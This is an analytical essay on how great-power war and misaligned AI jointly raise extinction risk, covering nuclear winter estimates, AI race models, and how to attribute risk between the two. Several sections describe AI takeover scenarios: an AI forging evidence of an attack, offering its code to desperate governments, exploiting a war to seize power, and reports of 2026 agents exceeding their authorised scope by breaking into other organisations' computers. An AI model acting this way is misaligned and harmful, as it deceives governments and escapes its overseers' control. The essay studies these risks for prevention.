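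Our distant ancestors survived for a very long time in small numbers with simple tools, so a small population isn't necessarily doomed. But they knew how to live without trade or machinery, and most survivors of a modern war would not. The survivors would also be left with a damaged climate and perhaps some unused weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. The evidence on nuclear winter seems to me to support this view, which makes the weapons that states use alongside nuclear ones especially important.

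### A baseline for a US-Russia nuclear war

In an essay for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Rodriguez put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at about 0.38% a year. If that rate stayed the same for the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, the chance of at least one exchange would be

1 − (1 − 0.0038)^74 ≈ 24.6%

Rodriguez separately estimated an 11% chance that an exchange would produce at least 50 teragrams of smoke, her threshold for a severe nuclear winter. Multiplying the two gives

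0.246 × 0.11 ≈ 2.7%

This estimate is the chance of a severe nuclear winter from a US-Russia war by 2100, not the chance of extinction, which would also require everyone to die. It doesn't adjust for AI, and it leaves out wars that involve China but not Russia.

Neither input is reliable. Rodriguez herself calls the yearly figures "deceptively precise". The 0.38% matches the average of three very different estimates. A study of past near misses gave 0.9% a year for an accidental war, a survey of 50 national security experts gave 0.24%, and forecasts that ran only to 2021 implied 0.01%. Over 74 years, the chance of war at these rates would be about 49%, 16% and less than 1%.

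The highest estimate depends on how near misses are interpreted. In 1960, an American warning system reported a Russian missile attack with 99.9% certainty. It had detected the moon rising, and officers worked this out after no other system raised an alarm. According to Rodriguez, several of these incidents ended similarly, which is weak evidence that the safeguards work. AI could help by distinguishing the moon from a missile. It could also remove the safeguard if one program combined all the sensor readings into a single answer and officers no longer saw when the sensors disagreed.

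The 11% is also fragile. Rodriguez first put it at just under 1%, then raised it after readers' comments led her to correct some formulas and change several assumptions about targets. It assumes the nuclear winter models are broadly right, so anyone who trusts Reisner's team more should use a lower figure. But if the models are right, smoke below the threshold could still cause a terrible famine, so the 2.7% understates the chance of mass death.

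If AI doubled the yearly chance of a nuclear exchange to 0.76%, for example, the chance of an exchange by 2100 would rise from 25% to 43%, and the chance of a severe nuclear winter from 2.7% to 4.7%. The original 2.7% would mean a 1 in 3,700 chance of extinction if one severe nuclear winter in 100 killed everyone, or 1 in 370,000 if only one in 10,000 did. Climate models cannot determine which estimate is more accurate, because survival would depend on what a few scattered communities did over many years.

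### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examines how anyone could kill every human with nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

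For nuclear weapons, they considered three ways that AI might cause a launch. A government could give AI a role in the decision, AI could deceive officials with propaganda or false technical data, or it could break into the systems that control the weapons. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the places with the most flammable material, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation.

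The researchers were more worried about pathogens. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone exposed to it, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the attacker would have to reach them afterwards. By then, the power stations and data centres that AI depends on would probably have lost the people who run them. The researchers could neither show that extinction by this route was likely nor rule it out.

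Ordinary climate change did not qualify as an extinction threat, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable reports that the researchers accepted this as a true extinction threat that might disprove their hypothesis, though they couldn't say why an attacker would need AI to release the gases.

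The methods could also be combined. A pathogen wouldn't have to kill as large a share of people if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. In every case, though, the researchers thought extinction was implausible unless somebody was deliberately trying to cause it. This is the most important result for great-power war, since governments at war almost always want their own people to survive.

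Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build, perhaps by accident, an AI that met all four of his requirements for wiping out humanity, which include having that objective and being able to operate without human support. Today's systems appear to fall short. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found they can't cause humanity to lose control, because they would need to be much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios also reports that some AI agents have recently acted on their own in malicious ways.

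The Existential Risk Observatory replies that taking control is much easier than killing everyone, so an AI could take control first and would then have no need to hurry. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. The group also sees no reason why a very capable AI would limit itself to RAND's three methods.

Having time would also weaken Vermeer's requirement that the AI be able to survive without human support. An AI in control could rely on people at first, keeping them alive to run its power stations until it had machines to replace them. The Rotterdam example is less convincing evidence about extinction, because nearly all of the Dutch survived the surrender.

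### Survivors with and without an enemy

A war normally leaves survivors whom nobody is trying to kill. One side may want to destroy the other, but it has little reason to hunt down farmers in New Zealand, and after a nuclear exchange it may not be able to. After a hostile AI takeover, survivors might still face a powerful enemy that is trying to kill them.

The difference matters because extinction requires every group of survivors to die out. Suppose 100 isolated communities remain after a war and each has a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The real chance would be higher because cold summers would affect many of them at once. An enemy would link their fates much more closely, because a method that found and killed one community would probably work on the others.

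*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* builds a similar judgement into a model of catastrophes involving AGI. It puts the chance that humanity never recovers from such a catastrophe at no more than 55% if humans still control the AI, but at up to 80% if they have lost control, because people who still control a badly behaved system probably have ways to limit the damage. These numbers are guesses, and they count permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, so they are better evidence that losing control makes recovery less likely than of how much less likely.

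This difference between war and misaligned AI has exceptions. A misaligned AI might want resources or security and leave people alive once they could no longer threaten it. And a war could keep killing people without any enemy directing it, if it left behind a contagious pathogen or weapons that continued to follow their last orders.

### Weapons that AI might help design

Nuclear weapons are the best-understood way for a great-power war to kill billions, but a future war might involve weapons that don't yet exist. In 2024, the Center on Long-Term Risk examined eight military technologies that AI could improve and sorted them by how soon they might become dangerous:

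| Timing | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Near-term | Bioweapons, cyberattacks |
| Intermediate | Autonomous drones, automated strategic command and control, faster weapons research |
| Long-term | Advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons, orbital weapons |

The report rates war as the biggest threat from human misuse of advanced AI, with high severity and moderate plausibility. Its scores come from "initial intuition and judgement", so they are useful for deciding what to study but can't be treated as probabilities. They also cover existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction.

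A weapon can rank highly without making extinction much more likely. Cyberattacks could help start a war or break the power grids that survivors need, but they couldn't directly kill people who farm by hand. Automated command systems mainly affect how quickly a war escalates. Drones could in principle pursue survivors, but they need energy, repairs and spare parts, which would be scarce after a collapse unless machines could supply them too.

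Bioweapons are different because a contagious disease can spread without further help from the attacker and could reach neutral countries that a nuclear war would have spared. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers them especially worrying in the near term because much of the work involves software, the potential damage is high and AI could lower the barriers to obtaining them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite research concluding that extinction from an engineered pathogen alone is extremely unlikely but possible, and suggest that extinction from a pathogen combined with other disasters may be more plausible. A country already short of food, doctors and electricity after a nuclear war would find an outbreak much harder to contain.

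Governments have a strong reason not to release such a disease, since it could kill their own citizens too. That reason would weaken if leaders believed they had a reliable vaccine, or if they expected to lose everything anyway. A government might also build such a weapon purely as a deterrent. An accident or a false alarm could then cause a catastrophe that no government wanted, which would be an exception to RAND's finding that extinction requires intent.

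Faster weapons research may be the hardest item in the table to assess, because it could produce weapons that nobody has thought of. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that technologies which don't yet exist are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction. We can learn little about such weapons from past wars and current arsenals. AI could also speed up work on vaccines, disease surveillance and emergency food, so the risk would depend heavily on whether these defences were ready before the weapons.

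## How war and misalignment can cause each other

A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but a misaligned AI that seized power during the war might hunt them down. War is therefore a bigger extinction risk if it makes an AI takeover more likely. Misaligned AI is also a bigger risk if it can start a war. But a war that destroyed the factories that make advanced chips could make a takeover less likely, at least for a while.

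### Racing to deploy AI before it is safe

A government that is at war, or expects to be, has a reason to deploy AI before making it safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents an influential model of this pressure.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

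Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount t, its chance of winning rises by t/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is t × s × e/µ. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by t, which costs it t/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

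s = µ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and µ = 1, there is no risk of disaster when enmity is 0.5, but a 50% risk when enmity is 1.

War would matter mainly because it raises enmity. In peacetime, an American president might dislike a Chinese success in AI but much prefer it to a disaster. In a war for national survival, the two could look equally bad. Wartime leaders might even prefer a disaster to a rival's success, which would be an enmity above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues leave out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning about this by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and say officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

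### When knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous

The model's more surprising result is that information can raise the risk. For two teams, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

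When everyone knows both teams' capabilities, a team that leads by D can make its rival give up only if it keeps its own safety level at or below D/e, where e is the level of enmity. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can have a safety level of at most 0.3, which means at least a 70% chance of disaster. Close races are therefore extremely dangerous, because teams that can see the race is close will take less care. The bottom row is an exception to the general pattern. When enmity is low and skill doesn't matter much more than risk-taking, disaster is less likely if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

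This is awkward for anyone who hopes, as Kreps does, that more transparency would make the AI race safer. But the model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, its chance of winning depends on its lead over its rival:

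P(state 1 wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−m × (k1 − k2)))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 73% of the time if m is 2, and more than 99% of the time if m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that letting states see each other's capabilities, rather than only their own, raises the risk if small leads are highly decisive and lowers it otherwise. States that discover a wide gap compete less, which outweighs the danger of close races unless a small lead nearly always wins.

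Which case fits AI depends on how the technology develops. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and much less so when success requires searching through many uncertain ideas. Transparency could be dangerous if states can reach superintelligence by building larger versions of today's systems, but it probably helps if superintelligence requires an unpredictable breakthrough.

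They also let the loser affect safety, while in the original model only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser affects safety, the more dangerous the race becomes. This version seems closer to a war, in which both sides would presumably deploy their systems and either could lose control.

### Evidence from weapons programmes

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is the best-known example of a government taking such a risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. The government pressed on, partly because it was unsure how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build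 one.

But wartime pressure didn't stop the physicists from investigating the danger, and they found it improbable. Germany had also surrendered two months before they tested the bomb in July 1945, so fear of a German bomb can't explain the decision to go ahead. The case is good evidence that governments will accept some risk of a global disaster during a war, but it doesn't show how much, because the physicists believed by then that the risk was tiny.

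States take similar risks in peacetime if they are afraid enough. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, even though he knew someone lower in the chain of command might do something foolish. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) treats this as the same kind of choice between military performance and shared safety.

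In their own model, states can wait until they understand a technology better. When enmity is moderate, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the lagging state is fairly close behind, it cuts corners because this is its only real chance of winning.

Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety techniques can increase the overall risk, because a state may respond by deploying a more powerful and more dangerous AI. This is less likely when enmity is high, since the state would probably have deployed the dangerous AI anyway. Safety research may therefore reduce risk most reliably when enmity is highest.

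### When self-interest favours restraint

A large shared danger can also restrain rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing forever can't be an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by slowing down. If it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

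They also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the 2016 model, by contrast, information about rivals often increases the danger. This is probably because teams in that model choose their safety level once and can't respond if a rival stops holding back. Governments can respond, which is a reason to prefer the newer model. But players in the newer model are also more willing to hold back when they care more about the future, and a government that expects to lose a war within months has little future to protect, so it has less reason to hold back.

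*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. War could change this, as a simple example based on the paper's payoffs shows. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe 0. If both countries hold back, each has an even chance of a safe win or a safe loss, so holding back is worth 1 − W/2. A country that races alone is certain to win but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85. Neither country gains by racing if W is below 0.3. If war made losing much worse and raised W to 0.8, holding back would be worth only 0.6, and both would be tempted to race.

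Restraint by one side may achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three AI companies going through a dangerous period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. If they race, they get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each may use to make AI more capable, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down less than they would under a common rule, and much of the benefit is lost. The inputs are illustrative and the model covers companies rather than states, but states at war would find it much harder to agree on a common rule than companies under one government would.

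### An AI that gains from a human war

A misaligned AI might also provoke a war between humans, or exploit one they had started. Nobody has seen an AI do this, so the argument depends on a scenario.

Rendall and colleagues describe several parts of such a scenario. A superintelligent AI could hack into critical systems or steal sensitive information and use either as leverage. They also quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A government losing a war would be an obvious candidate. To start a war, the AI might instead forge evidence of an attack, or make two governments so confident of victory that neither would compromise.

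A misaligned AI could have a motive to start a war even if it had no interest in harming people. Humans might fear that the AI was about to overpower them, while the AI might expect them to shut it down. Each could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. Fearon illustrated this problem with two gunslingers. A war between humans would also help the AI by distracting the people most able to stop it.

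The scenario depends on several demanding assumptions. The AI must have long-term goals that conflict with human control, and it must expect to be more powerful after the war than it would have been without one. It must influence the right leaders without being caught, since discovery could unite the two enemies against it. It must also survive the war. An AI that depended on data centres and power stations could easily destroy itself, because they would be tempting targets in a great-power war.

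Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that AI systems out-persuade expert humans. But persuading a government to attack a nuclear power is much harder, because officials can check claims with other agencies and would lose a great deal if they were wrong.

An AI that could plan this carefully might prefer peace, because companies and governments could keep giving it more work and authority, and nobody would be bombing its hardware. Provoking a war makes the most sense for an AI that expects humans to discover its aims soon or expects the fighting to stay limited.

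Exploiting a war that has already begun would require much less of a misaligned AI than provoking one, so it is more plausible. The AI would not have to trick anybody into fighting, and an army might already have given it control of weapons and factories. Commanders who depended on it to win would be reluctant to switch it off even if they became suspicious. But the AI would still have to be capable of taking power and then keeping it without human support.

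### When military AI escalates a crisis

A military AI could escalate a crisis against its operators' wishes without trying to take power. People often describe this as AI "going rogue", but the same unwanted attack could come from several kinds of failure. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish misalignment from human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment, and warn that these need not have the same causes or call for the same safeguards. It therefore helps to ask what would have prevented the attack:

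| What happens | Kind of failure | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| A warning system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack | Malfunction | More accurate sensors and software |
| A system trained to win simulated wars hides an enemy's ceasefire offer | Misalignment | Training that reflected what commanders really wanted |
| Two systems follow their orders, and each responds to the other within seconds | Dangerous interaction | Time for people to intervene, or limits agreed between the rivals |
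| A general lets a system attack on its own, knowing that it is unreliable | Reckless delegation | Keeping that authority with people |

Malfunction and misalignment can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A system might falsely report an attack because it misread its data, which is a malfunction, or because alarming reports earned high scores in training and left it with the wrong aim, which is misalignment. Better data would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

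Stafford and colleagues note that an accidental war is more likely when both sides automate their strategic analysis, because the two systems can interact in ways that neither side expected. Each system could pass all its own army's tests and still interact dangerously with the other, because neither army could test its system against the enemy's secret software. Such interactions are sometimes called "flash wars", after the "flash crashes" that automated trading has caused in stock markets.

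One event can belong in several rows. If a general ignores a failed test and deploys a misaligned system that then attacks, either better training of the system or a more careful general would have prevented the attack. Reckless delegation also turns other failures into disasters, since a mistaken report causes much less harm when the AI system receiving it can't act on it. Stafford and colleagues quote researchers who think the riskiest period comes right after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most common. War would push armies to use their AI systems during that period.

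None of these cases is an AI takeover. A misaligned system that caused a nuclear exchange might be destroyed along with the cities, leaving nobody in control. Because it would have gained no lasting power, the result would belong in the cell for war without takeover. Counting only takeovers therefore misses the extinction risk that misalignment can add by causing war.

The evidence that military AI would escalate a real crisis is indirect. Language models often escalate in wargames, and past warning systems produced false alarms. Rendall and colleagues cite Payne's argument that AI that assumed its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. They also accept that delegating decisions to AI could make those decisions more rational.

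Armed forces have good reasons to avoid weapons they can't reliably control, and people still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues warn that automating that decision might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The risk may therefore depend less on how cautious the average military is than on how cautious the most desperate one is.

In 2026, AI agents at leading developers exceeded the scope their operators had authorised, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. That is far from starting a war, which would require an agent to reach a military or government network, do something that looked like an attack by a state, and leave its victim convinced that a rival was responsible. War would follow only if the victim then retaliated with force and neither government backed down. The incidents are better evidence that developers can't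 always keep agents within limits than that those agents would choose to start a war.

### Could a war delay dangerous AI?

War could also reduce the risk of a takeover by destroying what developers need to build advanced AI. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is one of the most likely places for a war between the United States and China. Fighting there could stop chip production for years. Attacks on data centres, laboratories and power stations would slow development further.

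How much the delay helps depends on how much safety research continues during it. In Gan's model, safety research makes every later stage of development less dangerous, and half of it needs no computing power. Suppose a war stopped AI development for a year before the dangerous period began, and safety researchers kept working without chips. On the model's assumptions, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 56%. If the researchers could also use computers as normal, it would fall to about 39%. If the war stopped their work completely, it would stay at 75%. These figures come from a scenario whose numbers Gan chose for illustration, and they exclude the war's other effects on AI development.

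The war would probably make the survivors less careful with AI. Each side would distrust the other more and might see superintelligence as a way to take revenge or win another war. In the 2016 model, this is higher enmity. The experts who understood AI safety might be dead or working on weapons, and agreements to inspect each other's projects would probably not survive the fighting.

Knowledge of how to build AI would also survive a war that destroyed the hardware. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, so a secret post-war project might not need the destroyed factories.

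Not every war would cause a delay. If the fighting didn't disrupt the chip supply, governments might spend much more on AI and develop it sooner, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Sabotage without war could slow projects, but it would give developers a reason to hide them. A delay would also save fewer lives if the war killed billions.

War could also plausibly reduce the risk of a takeover, if it lasted long enough to destroy most advanced chips and left one cautious government in charge. The risk would probably increase after a short war that left two frightened governments with their laboratories intact. The net effect depends on how long the war delays AI development and how people use that time. Barnett and Scher list how long a country would need to rebuild domestic chip production as an open research question.

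### Rivalry as a common cause

As Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram suggests, rivalry between states could make both war and misalignment more likely, even if neither caused the other. Rivalry may tempt developers to cut corners and lead governments to keep their research secret and refuse to cooperate on making AI safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that relations between the great powers are equally likely to be tense or calm. When they are tense, the chance of war is 20% and the chance of a takeover is 10%. When they are calm, the chances are 2% and 1%. Suppose also that neither event affects the other. The overall chances are 11% for war and 5.5% for a takeover, and multiplying these gives a 0.6% chance of both. The true chance is 1%, because wars and takeovers both happen mostly when relations are tense.

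The race for AGI is likely to intensify as the United States and China compete more broadly, according to the summary of the RAND collection that includes Kreps's chapter. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first, and the Trump administration has cited the fear of losing ground to argue against regulation.

China may not be racing the United States to superintelligence, however. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that it is trying to get there first. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. If they are right, rivalry over superintelligence explains less of today's risk than many people assume. But they warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

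Some changes also reduce one danger while increasing the other. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a large lead in AI, then use up part of it to make its systems safe. The 2016 model gives this some support, because a leader with a larger lead can choose a higher safety level without losing its lead. But a larger lead gives China more reason to attack before it falls too far behind. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China won't start a preventive war and that an American government would care enough about safety to slow down.

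Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. Convincing them that the danger is real could therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover but increase the risk of war, unless they also came to believe that their rival would hold back.

### Two approaches to the joint problem

Barnett and Scher compare four strategic paths and rate the risks of each separately. Two of the risks they rate are loss of control and war:

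| Path | Loss of control | War |
|---|---|---|
| Build the means to stop AI development worldwide, then halt it | Low | Low |
| An American national project to dominate AI | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | Mid |
| States slow each other down by threatening sabotage | Mid | High |

Judging by the ratings, the two risks often rise and fall together, but not always. An American national project raises both. Threats of sabotage raise the risk of war but lower the risk of losing control, because they slow AI development.

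The two columns measure different kinds of harm, though. Barnett and Scher think loss of control would probably lead to human extinction, but they define war as any conflict between great powers over AI that causes catastrophic harm. A "High" for war therefore doesn't mean the same risk of extinction as a "High" for loss of control. The ratings also include no rule for classifying a war that leads to a takeover, which could reasonably count in either column.

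Rendall and colleagues trace three dangers to the race to superintelligence: a rival could win, the race could cause a war, or humans could lose control of AI. This makes the dangers' shared cause much clearer than rating each one separately would. They consider loss of control potentially far worse than the other two, but they don't estimate how likely each danger is or how much the dangers overlap. They argue that the race could speed up the automation of nuclear decisions, but say little about whether a war might delay dangerous AI.

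Rendall and colleagues also disagree with Barnett and Scher about what to do. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to halt AI development worldwide, though they admit this would be difficult and wouldn't be a complete strategy. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on AI can hold in the long run, and put more hope in sharing safety research. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share a method that prevents this. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

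*The IAEA Solution* argues that a leading country can also sometimes avoid a race by sharing other discoveries with a rival in exchange for its agreement not to pursue a dangerous technology. Neither kind of sharing would work equally well against every link between war and AI. A reliable method of aligning AI would make a takeover less likely even if war broke out, but an aligned military AI would still fight the war its government ordered, and generals would have more confidence in their weapons.

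## Why the two risks cannot simply be added

Anyone who adds an estimate of extinction from war to an estimate of extinction from misaligned AI may count futures with both a great-power war and an AI takeover twice. The addition rule of probability corrects for this. For any two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If 30% of days are windy, 20% are rainy and 10% are both, then 40% of days are windy or rainy, not 50%. Adding the two figures gives the right total only if the events never happen together.

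A single extinction can easily have more than one cause. *Combination existential risks* points out that this is common among endangered animals. The black-footed ferret, for example, is endangered because it lost its habitat and because hunting and plague reduced the prairie dogs it eats.

### Three routes to extinction

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. The chance of a great-power war over some period is 20%. The chance of an AI takeover is 15% if there is a war and 8% if there isn't. A takeover has a 50% chance of killing everyone, a war without a takeover has a 2% chance, and humanity survives if neither happens.

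| Future | Probability of this future | Chance that everyone dies in it | Probability of extinction by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| War and takeover | 20% × 15% = 3% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Takeover without war | 80% × 8% = 6.4% | 50% | 3.2% |
| War without takeover | 20% × 85% = 17% | 2% | 0.34% |
| Neither | 80% × 92% = 73.6% | 0% | 0% |

No future belongs in two rows, so the last column can be added up to give a total extinction risk of 5.04%. Sienicki and Sienicki note that such branches are mutually exclusive even when the mechanisms behind them interact.

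An AI specialist who counts every extinction involving a takeover gets 1.5% + 3.2% = 4.7%. A war specialist who counts every extinction involving a war gets 1.5% + 0.34% = 1.84%. Both figures are right, but both include the 1.5% risk of an extinction involving a takeover and a war. Adding them counts that 1.5% twice and gives 6.54%, which is about 30% more than the correct total of 5.04%.

The overlap has to be estimated directly. Multiplying 4.7% by 1.84%, as if the two kinds of extinction were independent, gives less than 0.09%, but the true overlap is about 17 times larger. This is partly because war makes takeovers more likely in the example. Even if the chance of a takeover were 8% with or without a war, the overlap would be 0.8%, because both specialists count the same extinction when a takeover kills everyone during a war.

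### How much does war contribute?

The example gives three reasonable answers to this question: 0.34, 1.04 and 1.84 percentage points.

The chance that a war kills everyone without an AI takeover is 0.34%. This figure is useful for deciding how much to spend on emergency food or on protecting remote communities from nuclear winter, since those measures might do little against a hostile AI.

The chance of an extinction that involves a great-power war in any way is 1.84%. This figure may be useful for forecasting, but it overstates the risk that war causes, because it includes 0.8 percentage points from AI takeovers that we would expect even if war had no effect on AI.

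If war were impossible, the chance of a takeover would be 8% and the chance of extinction would be 4%, so the total chance of extinction would fall by 1.04 points. Of this, 0.34 points come from wars that kill everyone without a takeover, and 0.7 points come from the extra takeovers that war causes (20% × 7% × 50%). A government deciding how hard to work for peace should use the 1.04-point figure. It could scale the figure down for partial reductions in the chance of war, so halving that chance would reduce the total by 0.52 points.

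The figure of 1.04 is based on the assumption that preventing war changes nothing else. The benefit could be larger if governments prevented war by becoming less hostile to each other, because they might also take more care with AI in peacetime. It could be smaller or even negative if they prevented war by handing their defences to AI systems that nobody understood.

There are four simple attribution rules for the 1.5% from futures with both a war and a takeover:

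| Rule for futures with both | Counted as war | Counted as takeover | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them under both headings | 1.84% | 4.7% | 6.54% |
| Count them under takeover | 0.34% | 4.7% | 5.04% |
| Count them under war | 1.84% | 3.2% | 5.04% |
| Count them under neither heading | 0.34% | 3.2% | 3.54% |

The second and third rules both give the right total. The second suits someone who classifies catastrophes by proximate cause, if the AI does the killing, and the third suits someone who classifies them by what happened first, if the war came before the takeover. But neither rule measures how much prevention would reduce the risk. Under the second, war appears to add only 0.34 points, about a third of the reduction from preventing it. Under the third, takeover appears to add 3.2 points, but making takeovers impossible would lower the total by 4.64 points. The remaining risk would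 be 0.4% overall, from the 2% chance that a war, if it happened, would kill everyone.

The reductions in extinction risk from preventing war and from preventing takeovers add up to 5.68 points, although there are only 5.04 points of risk to remove. The sum is larger because some extinctions could be avoided by preventing either the war or the takeover, so they are counted in both reductions. Doing both would therefore reduce the risk by less than the sum.

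### Causes of disease that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. They measure how much a cause matters by its attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear if the cause did. Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*, write it as

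attributable fraction = (P(disease) − P(disease without the cause)) / P(disease)

When the outcome is extinction instead of disease, the attributable fractions in the example are 21% for war (1.04/5.04) and 92% for takeover (4.64/5.04), which add up to 113%.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give a hypothetical example of head and neck cancer rates. Each year there are 12 cases per 100,000 people who smoke and drink alcohol, 4 per 100,000 who only smoke, 3 per 100,000 who only drink, and 1 per 100,000 who do neither. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. If they had never drunk, their rate would have been 4, so 67% are attributable to drinking. These shares add to 142% because some cases needed both causes.

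Real figures can be even higher. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* reports that the shares of ischaemic heart disease attributed to diet, smoking, air pollution and other risk factors add up to almost 270%, and those for lung cancer to 133%. The usual correction assumes that the causes act independently, and multiplies together the shares of disease that would remain after removing each one. The causes in the war example don't act independently, so the correction would leave 79% × 8%, or about 6%, of the extinction risk, when removing both causes would in fact leave none.

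Misunderstanding these shares can lead people to dismiss a real danger. Rothman and Greenland describe a 1970s dispute over a claim that up to 40% of cancer was attributable to workplace exposures. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and replied that too little was left for work to account for 40%. But the same case of cancer can be attributable to both smoking and work, so the sum of the shares has no upper limit. Someone who argued that war can account for at most 8% of extinction risk, because takeovers already account for 92%, would be making the same error. In the example, preventing war would remove 21% of the risk.

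In Pearce and Greenland (2022), *On causal and preventive interdependence*, 1,000 imaginary people smoke and work with asbestos, and 35 of them get lung cancer. Of these cases, 21 need both exposures, 9 need only smoking, 4 need only asbestos and 1 would have happened anyway. Removing only smoking would prevent 30 cases, and removing only asbestos would prevent 25. Adding these gives 55, more than the 35 cases that occurred, because it counts the 21 joint cases twice.

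This breakdown depends on assumptions about individuals that we can't confirm from the overall rates. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people who both fall ill if they have both exposures, while either exposure alone would make only one of them ill. Each person may be vulnerable to a different exposure, or one may fall ill from either exposure and the other only from both together. The rates are the same in both cases, but the exposures work together only in the second.

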